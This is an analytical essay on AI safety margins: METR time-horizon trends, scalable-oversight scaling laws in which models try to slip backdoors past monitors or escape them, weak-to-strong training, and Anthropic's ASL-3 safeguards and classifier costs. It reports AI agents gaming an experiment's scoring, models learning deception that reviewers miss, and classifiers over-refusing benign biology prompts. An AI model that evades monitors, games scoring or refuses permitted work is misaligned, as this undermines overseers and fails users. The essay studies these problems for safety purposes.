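METR first estimated time horizons in March 2025 and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old figures for the earliest models. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days with the old task set to 131 with the new one, and for models since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89.

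Part of that change came from the choice of tasks. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models measured on both the old and new task sets. A doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 2.3x on the new ones (uncertainty range 2.0x to 2.6x). METR considers the new set an improvement but says it had no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

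Forecasts of time horizons have also been both too high and too low. Greenblatt (2025) reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having seen reasonably strong arguments for horizons of 8 hours by August 2025. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Models passed 8 hours about six months later, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours.

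Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, underestimated progress instead. On January 14, 2026, she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result in February, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that this forecast was much too conservative. She now guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

A panel of experts and superforecasters made a similar error that spring in forecasting the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.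 The experts' median date for 8 hours was 2030. Even on the slow 196-day trend, the horizon would grow from 1.5 to 8 hours by the summer of 2027, so the experts either expected a sharp slowdown or didn't trust the trend.

### A test suite has a design load too

A test can tell two strong models apart only if it contains tasks that at least one of them fails. METR's suite therefore has a design load of its own, set by the longest tasks it contains in useful numbers. For each model, METR fits this curve:

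chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^slope)

The slope describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find where the curve crosses 50%, METR needs tasks on both sides of that point. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR has few failures with which to fit the long-task end of the curve, so the estimate depends more on the shape METR assumes.

The confidence interval shows this happening. METR calculates it by repeatedly redrawing the tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. If a redraw leaves out a few of the hardest tasks, the estimated horizon rises sharply, so near the ceiling the interval widens mostly at the top. The tasks added in January had narrowed the interval, lowering the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Within weeks, the interval for Opus 4.6 was wide again, running from 5.3 to 66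 hours. Since no task was longer than 30 hours, the top of that range was extrapolated. If horizons double every 131 days, the interval covers about 16 months of progress.

In May, the published estimate of Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least 16 hours". Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR had listed 13 months earlier, had a horizon of 1 hour on the same tasks. That increase takes four doublings, or 26 months at the original pace.

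Opus 4.6's result also depended on details that mattered less for weaker models. About 15% of the tasks were public, and without them its horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Alexander Barry of METR also altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon lies further inside the range of task lengths, but a different curve could as much as double it for recent models.

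Adding longer tasks to the test is slow and expensive because METR has to time people doing them. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January suite that took 8 hours or more. It estimated the rest, and about 80% of METR's estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

Very long tasks may also measure something different from shorter ones. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argued that months of software work can usually be split among several people working in parallel. If AI agents can divide the work too, a model that reliably handles two-week tasks might complete much longer projects. She doubted that this would work fully, because somebody has to understand the project well enough to divide it.

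METR tried again in November 2026 with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks are far longer than before and some call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new AI tests, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

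How much a test's ceiling matters depends on where the capability threshold is. A result of "at least 16 hours" shows that a model has passed an 8-hour threshold. If the threshold is 40 hours, the model could be on either side, and a developer can't use the result to argue that stronger safeguards are unnecessary. METR's readers had some notice because the intervals widened before the warning appeared, but a test that reports only a score doesn't provide that notice.

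### Evidence that progress has sped up

In April 2026, Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures: its own index of general capability, METR's time horizons, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for models that reason in writing (reasoning models) and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact rate.

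The exception was WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Progress on it was steady, though Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed faster progress focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can train on the result. Progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to grade, such as persuasion.

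METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled relied partly on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread the blogger still adds to, points out that OpenAI's models sped up similarly in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Each company's pace has roughly doubled once, so the best models overall are not improving at four times the original rate. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

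METR thinks most of the acceleration at Anthropic probably comes from AI doing AI research, but outsiders can't check this against the evidence Anthropic removed. The disagreement matters for safety margins because AI that speeds up AI research could keep raising the growth rate, while late adoption of a training method raises it only once.

In November 2026, OpenAI published another kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

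That doesn't mean capability is now growing seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet on METR's current tasks, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has one of over 3.5 hours. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in December and pointed out that loss does not depend on this stage. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A safety buffer measured in loss would have missed most of that growth.

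The bend may also have a fairly ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the rapid fall should end once the backlog is used up. Mowshowitz notes that the test used little data, all of it OpenAI's own code, and that newer models split text into different units, which can shift the score.

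Capability indexes show no matching bend. Researchers at METR tentatively suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output, so a model that predicts text better may not gain as much from writing at length (reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

### The range of growth rates

METR's estimates of the doubling time translate into these yearly growth rates for the time horizon:

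| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, mixed tasks | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023, old tasks | 165 days | 4.6x |
| Since 2023, new tasks | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17x |

The fastest rate is nearly five times the slowest. A safety factor of 1.5, like an aircraft's, would last almost four months at 3.6x a year and less than two at 17x. The best single estimate is probably 131 days, because it uses the newer tasks and a longer run of models than the 89-day figure. METR's confidence interval for it is 107 to 161 days, or about 5x to 11x a year. All four estimates predate Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so growth since then may have exceeded 17x a year.

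These rates can't simply replace the ones for effective compute, such as the 9x and 35x a year in Anthropic's policies. Converting between the two would require known figures for both from many models. Costa found public figures for both training computation and time horizon for only seven models, and the computation figures don't account for better training methods.

Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR has overestimated every task's length by the same factor, every model's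 horizon is too long by that factor, but the growth rate is unaffected. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to its stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

Multiplying task length by the same factor can add very different amounts of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time across both ranges would mean that real progress had sped up.

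There is also little independent evidence to check METR's results against. Of the 71 measurements in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon work. Epoch AI's study of acceleration used METR's horizons as one of its four measures, so a flaw in METR's tasks would affect part of that study.

Finally, models do worse on real work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from test scores, and found that the horizons for real work were 33 and 41 times shorter. At 131 days per doubling, a 33-fold gap equals almost two years of progress. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests.

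Which horizon to plan for depends on the threat. A filter against hacking should assume the longer horizon, because someone using a model to break into a computer quickly learns whether an attempt worked, much as in a benchmark. For a long covert project with no clear measure of success, the shorter horizon may be more accurate.

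## Weaker supervisors for stronger models

A company that doesn't yet trust its newest model needs others to check the model's work, usually people or older models with a longer record. At many tasks, both are now weaker than the model they supervise. Researchers call the problem of supervising a more capable system "scalable oversight".

A weaker supervisor can succeed because checking work is often easier than doing it. An editor can find a hole in an argument that she couldn't have written herself, but she is more likely to miss one when the writer is better. A weaker supervisor therefore has a design load, which is the largest gap in ability at which it still catches most serious problems. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which weaker language models judged stronger ones. Supervision worked in some settings but failed when the gap became too large.

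Past that point, training the model on a supervisor's verdicts may do harm by making the model harder to supervise. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* explains that a fallible reviewer sometimes ranks a confident falsehood above an honest answer, and that training then rewards the model for the kind of deception its reviewers miss.

### Ratings borrowed from chess

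To measure how supervision weakens as the gap grows, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings, which the statistician Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

chance that the lower-rated side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

The lower-rated side wins 24% of games when the rating gap is 200 points, about 9% when it is 400, and 1% when it is 800.

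The Elo scale avoids part of Lewis's objection that no measure of AI has equal steps, because a given gap in ratings means the same chance of winning anywhere on the scale. Its zero is still arbitrary. Elo originally wanted 1500 to be the median for players keen enough to join the US Chess Federation, according to the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), but he could have picked any other number. Designers can therefore set a safety margin in Elo points, but not a factor of safety, because the ratio between two ratings depends on where the zero is.

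Large margins also reduce failures less on this scale than they do for beams. If a beam's strength and load follow normal distributions, doubling the reliability index from 2 to 4 cuts failures from 2.3% to about 0.003%. Doubling a supervisor's lead from 400 Elo points to 800 only cuts them from 9% to 1%. Each further 400 points makes failure about ten times rarer, so a supervisor would need a lead of 1,600 points to fail in only one game out of 10,000.

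Elo ratings assume that one ranking fits all the players. If a monitor beats most strong models but keeps losing to one weaker model with an unusual style, its rating will not show that weakness.

### Skill as a line with two plateaus

Engels and colleagues treat supervision as a game between a Guard that supervises and a Houdini that tries to get past it. Language models played both roles in all pairings. The researchers used the results to rate each model twice in each game, once as Guard and once as Houdini.

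They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The Arena ratings ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o.

They expected skill at any game to depend on general ability in this way:

- Below some minimum ability, skill is flat, because the player can't really play. A toddler loses every game of chess.
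- Above the minimum, skill rises in a straight line. Its slope is the number of game points a player gains for each extra point of general ability.
- Above some higher level, skill is flat again because there is nothing left to learn. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

To check this, the researchers used a counting game in which two players take turns to say between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The best strategy is to end your turns on 1, 6, 11 and 16. The researchers asked models to write programs to play it, and the programs' ratings showed both plateaus and the rise between them. Some of the weaker models did not fit the line, possibly because people on Chatbot Arena vote for answers they like as well as for intelligent ones.

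Once a supervisor reaches the upper plateau, replacing the supervisor with a smarter one no longer helps, and the safety margin shrinks for as long as the supervised model keeps improving. If the model reaches its own plateau first, a supervisor that is good enough at that point will remain so.

### Success in four games

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and the supervisor picks a winner. In Mafia, a party game, the supervisors are five villagers who try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, a model puts a hidden flaw into a short program and the supervisor reviews the code. The model wins only if the program still passes its original tests, the flaw works and the supervisor doesn't flag it. In Wargames, a story told in five rounds, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it. A third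 model narrates and decides what happens.

From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimated how often supervision would succeed if the supervised model were 400 points above the supervisor in general ability:

| Game | Model's skill as general ability rises | Supervisor's skill as general ability rises | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | about constant | rises | 51.7% |
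| Mafia | rises | rises faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | rises steeply | nearly flat | 10.0% |
| Wargames | about constant | rises | 9.4% |

These estimates already include the best possible chain of intermediate supervisors, in which each model checks a slightly stronger one. Success generally falls further as the capability gap between supervisor and model grows.

Debate has by far the highest success rate at this gap, 51.7%, but a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. Random players almost never win the other three games, so the 13.5% in Mafia may reflect more real supervision than the result in Debate.

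All four figures are extrapolations. The strongest model in the study was 274 points above the weakest, so the researchers never observed a gap of 400. They also assumed that neither side would reach its upper plateau.

### Why the slope matters more than today's score

Backdoor Code shows how a single score can lead developers to overestimate the safety margin of code review. Among the models in the study, supervisors had the advantage, and even the strongest models got past the weakest supervisors only about half the time. But the models' skill rises much faster than the supervisors', so the advantage shrinks with every generation.

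Suppose a supervisor leads today's model by 400 points in some game and so succeeds 91% of the time. The table shows what remains after the model gains 200 or 400 points of general ability. The slopes in the first two rows are ones Engels and colleagues use to illustrate their theory, and the third row simplifies the pattern they found in Debate. No row is the exact fit for a particular game.

| Slope for model and supervisor | Model +200, supervisor unchanged | Model +200, supervisor +100 | Model +400, supervisor unchanged | Model +400, supervisor +200 |
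|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 76% | 85% | 50% | 76% |
| 2 and 1 | 50% | 64% | 9% | 24% |
| 0 and 1 | 91% | 95% | 91% | 97% |

All three supervisors have a 91% success rate today. After the model gains 400 points and each supervisor gains half as many, their success rates range from 24% to 97%.

The slopes also determine how long a margin lasts:

general points the model can gain = spare game points / (model's slope − supervisor's slope × supervisor's share of the gain)

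If the developer needs at least 75% success, the supervisor needs a lead of 191 points, which leaves a margin of 209 from its lead of 400. If the supervisor's and model's slopes are both 1, the margin lasts until the model has gained 209 points if the supervisor stays the same, or 418 if the supervisor gains half as much as the model. If the model's slope is 2, those figures fall to 105 and 139. For a supervisor that gains half as much as the model, lowering the model's slope from 2 to 1 makes the margin last three times as long, while doubling the margin makes it last only twice as long.

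If the slopes are 2 and 1, the supervisor would have to gain two points for every one the model gains to keep its lead. It would soon be more capable than the model, and the developer would need something to supervise the supervisor.

A favourable slope isn't enough if the supervisor starts too far behind. In Wargames, the supervisors improve with general ability and the models hardly do, yet supervision succeeds least often there because escapes are common even at the start. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing tasks in which the supervisor starts ahead and gains more from extra intelligence than the model does. A developer can estimate the slopes only by running the same test on several generations of models, because testing one generation gives a single point on each line.

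### Chains of supervisors

Many proposals for supervising very capable AI rely on a chain. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. This makes each gap smaller, but every link has to hold. If both slopes are 1, the chance of success is

[1 / (1 + 10^((gap / n − lead) / 400))]^n

where n is the number of links and the lead is how far a supervisor would be ahead in the game if it and the model had equal general ability. Suppose the first supervisor is 500 points below the final model:

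| Links | Success with a lead of 200 | Success with a lead of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 64% |
| 2 | 18% | 78% |
| 3 | 16% | 79% |
| 4 | 14% | 78% |

In one case that Engels and colleagues illustrate, with a lead of 200, the best chain raises success by only three percentage points, and longer chains soon make things worse. With a lead of 600, a chain helps considerably, raising success from about 5% to about 95% in some of their calculations. If the model would have the advantage at equal ability, a single step appears to be best.

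When the game strongly favours supervisors, the best number of links is roughly the gap divided by 174, or about nine for a gap of 1,500 points. But each link takes time, because the developer must train and check the next supervisor before relying on it. A long chain might therefore not be ready until after the final model has improved again.

The formula also multiplies the links' success rates as if they were independent. If a supervisor at the bottom approves a model with a hidden fault, that model then supervises the next one, and the fault may spread up the chain. Engels and colleagues say that dependence between links could compound errors or reduce them, and they tested only single links.

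They also calculate how long control would last if a developer had to repeat this regularly and one failure meant losing control permanently. At 90% success each time, the chance of still having control falls below half after about 6.6 rounds, or a little over three years with two new generations of models a year. At 51.7%, the figure for Debate, the chance falls below half after about one round.

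### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

A supervisor can also teach. In 2023 Burns and colleagues used a weak model to train a strong one, as a stand-in for people training systems more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their procedure in three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Use its answers, mistakes included, to train a larger model.
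3. Train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

gap recovered = (strong model with weak supervision − weak supervisor) / (strong model with correct answers − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model it trained scores 75%, and the same strong model trained on correct answers scores 80%, the fraction of the gap recovered is 0.75. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. This was surprising because they had trained the strong model to match the weak model's answers, yet it outperformed the weak model. One plausible explanation is that the strong model already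 has much of the ability, and weak answers are enough to bring it out.

Later experiments found limits to weak supervision. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a supervisor with 7 billion parameters, or weights, improved a 7-billion-parameter model much more than a supervisor with 1.5 billion did. The size gap didn't fully explain the results, since a 3-billion-parameter supervisor with a 7-billion-parameter student worked better than a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor with a 3-billion-parameter student, although the size ratios are similar. Stronger students may therefore make better use of weak teaching.

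*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a test of the method on images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, in which the strong model did worse than its weak supervisor on 11 of them. More supervision doesn't necessarily help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* points to large experiments in which adding more examples labelled by the weaker model eventually destroyed the gain.

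Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models by reinforcement learning with little data, unreliable rewards, or rewards that the models produced themselves. Models that generalised went through a long period in which training reward and test results rose together, while those that reached a high reward quickly were mostly memorising. Developers can watch the reward during training, so a quick rise to a high level might show them before deployment that a supervisor is too weak for the model.

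Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a recent experiment in which two researchers spent seven days improving the method for a small pair of Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude, working as agents, then spent another five days on it, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. But the improvement did not carry over to production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

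The 97% result is less reassuring because the agents had an answer key. They could try an idea, see the score and try again, and Anthropic found that they sometimes gamed the scoring in ways it hadn't anticipated. When people supervise a model on work that nobody can grade, the developer has no answer key and can't train the comparison model in step 3, so it can't calculate how much of the gap it has recovered. Anthropic now considers designing good tests the main bottleneck in such research.

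### From games to real supervision

The four games are rough proxies, and their errors don't all bias the results in the same direction. Engels and colleagues told models to deceive instead of training them to, which may understate what a truly hostile model could do. The programs in Backdoor Code were short and their flaws often obvious to a person, whereas real software spans many files. In Debate, the researchers assumed the two debaters really opposed each other.

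Other features may make the outlook too pessimistic. In Backdoor Code, stronger models succeeded more often because more of their flaws worked, and the working flaws were no harder to spot. If that remains true, the models' advantage should stop growing once nearly all their flaws work, and the 10% estimate would be too low.

Wargames is probably the weakest evidence. Planning an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, as narrator, determined every outcome. The same invented scientist appeared in about 12% of the transcripts, which suggests that the narrator's tendencies influenced the results. They may partly explain the flat line for the models.

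A game also ends after one contest, while a deployed model may have many chances to misbehave. A supervisor that catches 91% of attempts has only a 39% chance of catching ten in a row, if the attempts are independent. But a developer that withdraws the model as soon as the supervisor catches it will usually stop it at the first attempt. The safety a supervisor provides therefore depends heavily on how the developer responds to an alarm.

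AI supervisors can improve, because a developer can replace an old monitor with a newer model it has come to trust. The half-rate columns in the table are probably more realistic than the fixed-supervisor columns, though the half rate is only an assumption. Human supervisors improve much more slowly without help. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can give people better oversight tools and more time to use them, and that AI agents leave detailed logs and can be monitored continuously, which people wouldn't accept for themselves.

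They also describe effects in the other direction. Automated researchers produce more experiments and code for people to review. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to notice errors. So a supervisor could get better at each check and still fall behind because there is too much to check. The ratings don't capture this, because supervisors in the games never have a backlog. Visible reasoning is also becoming a less dependable safeguard.

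Some researchers are trying to get more out of weak supervision. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* uses a simple detector, trained on a model's internal activity, to help direct scarce expert attention to the answers most likely to be deceptive. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines ways of making AI agents act cautiously with conformal methods, which use past cases to set a cut-off that keeps errors below a chosen rate. It offers formal guarantees for agents already in use. Such guarantees usually depend on new cases resembling the old ones, so a developer would probably have to recalibrate the cut-off for each stronger model.

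## Safeguards switched on before they were shown to be needed

If a developer can't tell how much a safety measure will have to withstand, it can install a stronger one early. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Every earlier Claude model had run under ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) acknowledges that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

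Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to treat a model as above a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. The threshold here was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For any model treated as above it, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 safeguards and check that the model didn't need the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that for "a substantial period" it might be unable to rule out the danger from models that weren't demonstrably close to the threshold. The policy therefore provided for applying some safeguards early, without limiting how early.

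Anthropic had decided months before, soon after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, that its next leading model would have the stricter safeguards whether or not tests had shown they were needed. Sonnet 3.7 had improved on tests related to biological weapons, and Anthropic wanted the safeguards ready in time. It also expected the first version of the safeguards to have faults that only use would reveal.

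### A result just under the line

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the testing report that accompanied the release, describes the experiment that came closest to measuring the threshold. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the internet-only group, 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4 (a smaller model released the same day), and 63% for the group with Opus 4.

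Anthropic's analysis put the acceptable limit at 2.8 times the score of the internet group, and significant extra danger at 5 times. Dividing 2.8 by each model's result gives a rough factor of safety:

| Model | Score relative to internet only | Factor of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53x | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70x | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53x | 1.1 |

Opus 4 technically passed, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was reasonable with groups this small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9.

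Other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.8 at which Anthropic would consider the threshold reached, and 0.72 on another, in the inconclusive range between 0.5 and 0.8. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and below the danger threshold of 27. Everyone in the planning trial also made mistakes that would have ruined the plan.

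The rule still left a lot to judgement. Sonnet 4's scores on the two virology tasks, 0.55 and 0.635, were also in the undecided zone, but Anthropic released the model under ASL-2 because the evidence as a whole showed only modest improvement.

OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. Its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web, rated the system's capability in biology and chemistry as high, although OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI took the same approach in its GPT-5 system card in August. Forecasters who had thought a high rating unlikely may have judged the models better than the outcome suggests, because OpenAI raised the rating as a precaution.

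### What Anthropic switched on

To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate models trained to recognise harmful content. They monitor what users ask and what Opus 4 answers, and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Slower monitors check conversations afterwards and catch more, though too late to stop an answer. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and aims to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of a report. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions.

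Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. For example, a second person has to approve any employee's access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data are meant to make copying such large files slow enough for staff to notice. About 5% of Anthropic's employees worked on security. The controls are designed to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not a government that specifically targets the company.

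According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and the company's August 2026 report downgraded its February verdict. Contractors are probably easier to trace than the general public, so the number may exaggerate the danger, but the classifiers provided no safety margin in those exchanges.

### The cost of the classifiers

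Early safeguards cost computing power, and they cost users some harmless requests that the classifiers wrongly block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, measured both for the first generation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the figures for its successor:

| Cost | First generation | Next generation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 23.7% | about 1% |
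| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% more | 0.05% |

The 0.38% figure comes from 5,000 conversations, or only about 19 extra refusals, so the true figure could easily have been 0.2% or 0.6%. Anthropic acknowledged that the earlier prototype was expensive and refused too much.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how they reduced the extra computation their classifiers need. They first built a classifier that judged each answer together with the question. It used about 50% more computation than the first generation, which would have brought the extra computation to roughly 36%. They then added a smaller classifier to screen everything first and pass on only the suspicious tenth. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced the computation by a factor of 5.4. They reduced it by a further factor of 8 by using a linear probe,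 a very simple detector that reads the main model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already produced that activity. Dividing 36% by 5.4 and then by 8 gives about 0.8%, close to the reported 1%.

Refusals also fell because the first stage no longer refuses anything. It can flag exchanges more readily, since a false alarm only sends the exchange to a better classifier. Anthropic's testers found the new system harder to get around than the old one, even though it is cheaper to run.

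These averages cover everyone who uses Claude, and most people never ask about viruses. Claude refuses biologists far more often. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports the share of benign biology prompts that models answer. For one Anthropic model, this share rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026. Some of the prompts were written to be close to the boundary, so models should answer ordinary biology homework more often. Even so, a refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic is compatible with a model that is nearly useless to some scientists.

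In August 2026, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model than Opus 4, cutting the number of blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still wouldn't help with dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that Fable 5's original safety margin was too wide.

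### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic's planning trial measured what people could write down, but making a weapon also takes manual skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The three central tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

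The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including the Opus 4 series, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody taught the participants laboratory technique, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to use.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube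 as more helpful than any single model.

The trial is stronger evidence against a very large effect than against any effect at all. The researchers planned it assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the central tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A separate panel of experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Forecasters who had underestimated AI on written tests overestimated how much it would help people with laboratory work.

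Other limits make the result hard to apply to a real attack. Participants received a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they didn't have to join the tasks into one continuous process. But many used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded a picture of their work, and beginners often can't recognise a wrong answer. A determined group would also have more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate and note that models have since improved.

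The trial's result is compatible with Anthropic's more recent judgements mainly because those judgements concern later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published 13 months after the trial ended, treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not with designing new ones. The threshold for known weapons is close to the one that applied to Opus 4, but it no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons and now requires a serious potential for catastrophic damage.

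"Treats as" does not mean that Opus 5.5 was found to have the ability. But according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of an earlier system card, Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold in April.

### How many months early

How early the safeguards were depends on which of these judgements marks the point at which Anthropic needed them:

| Model taken to be the first that needed them | Date | Months after Opus 4's release |
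|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0 |
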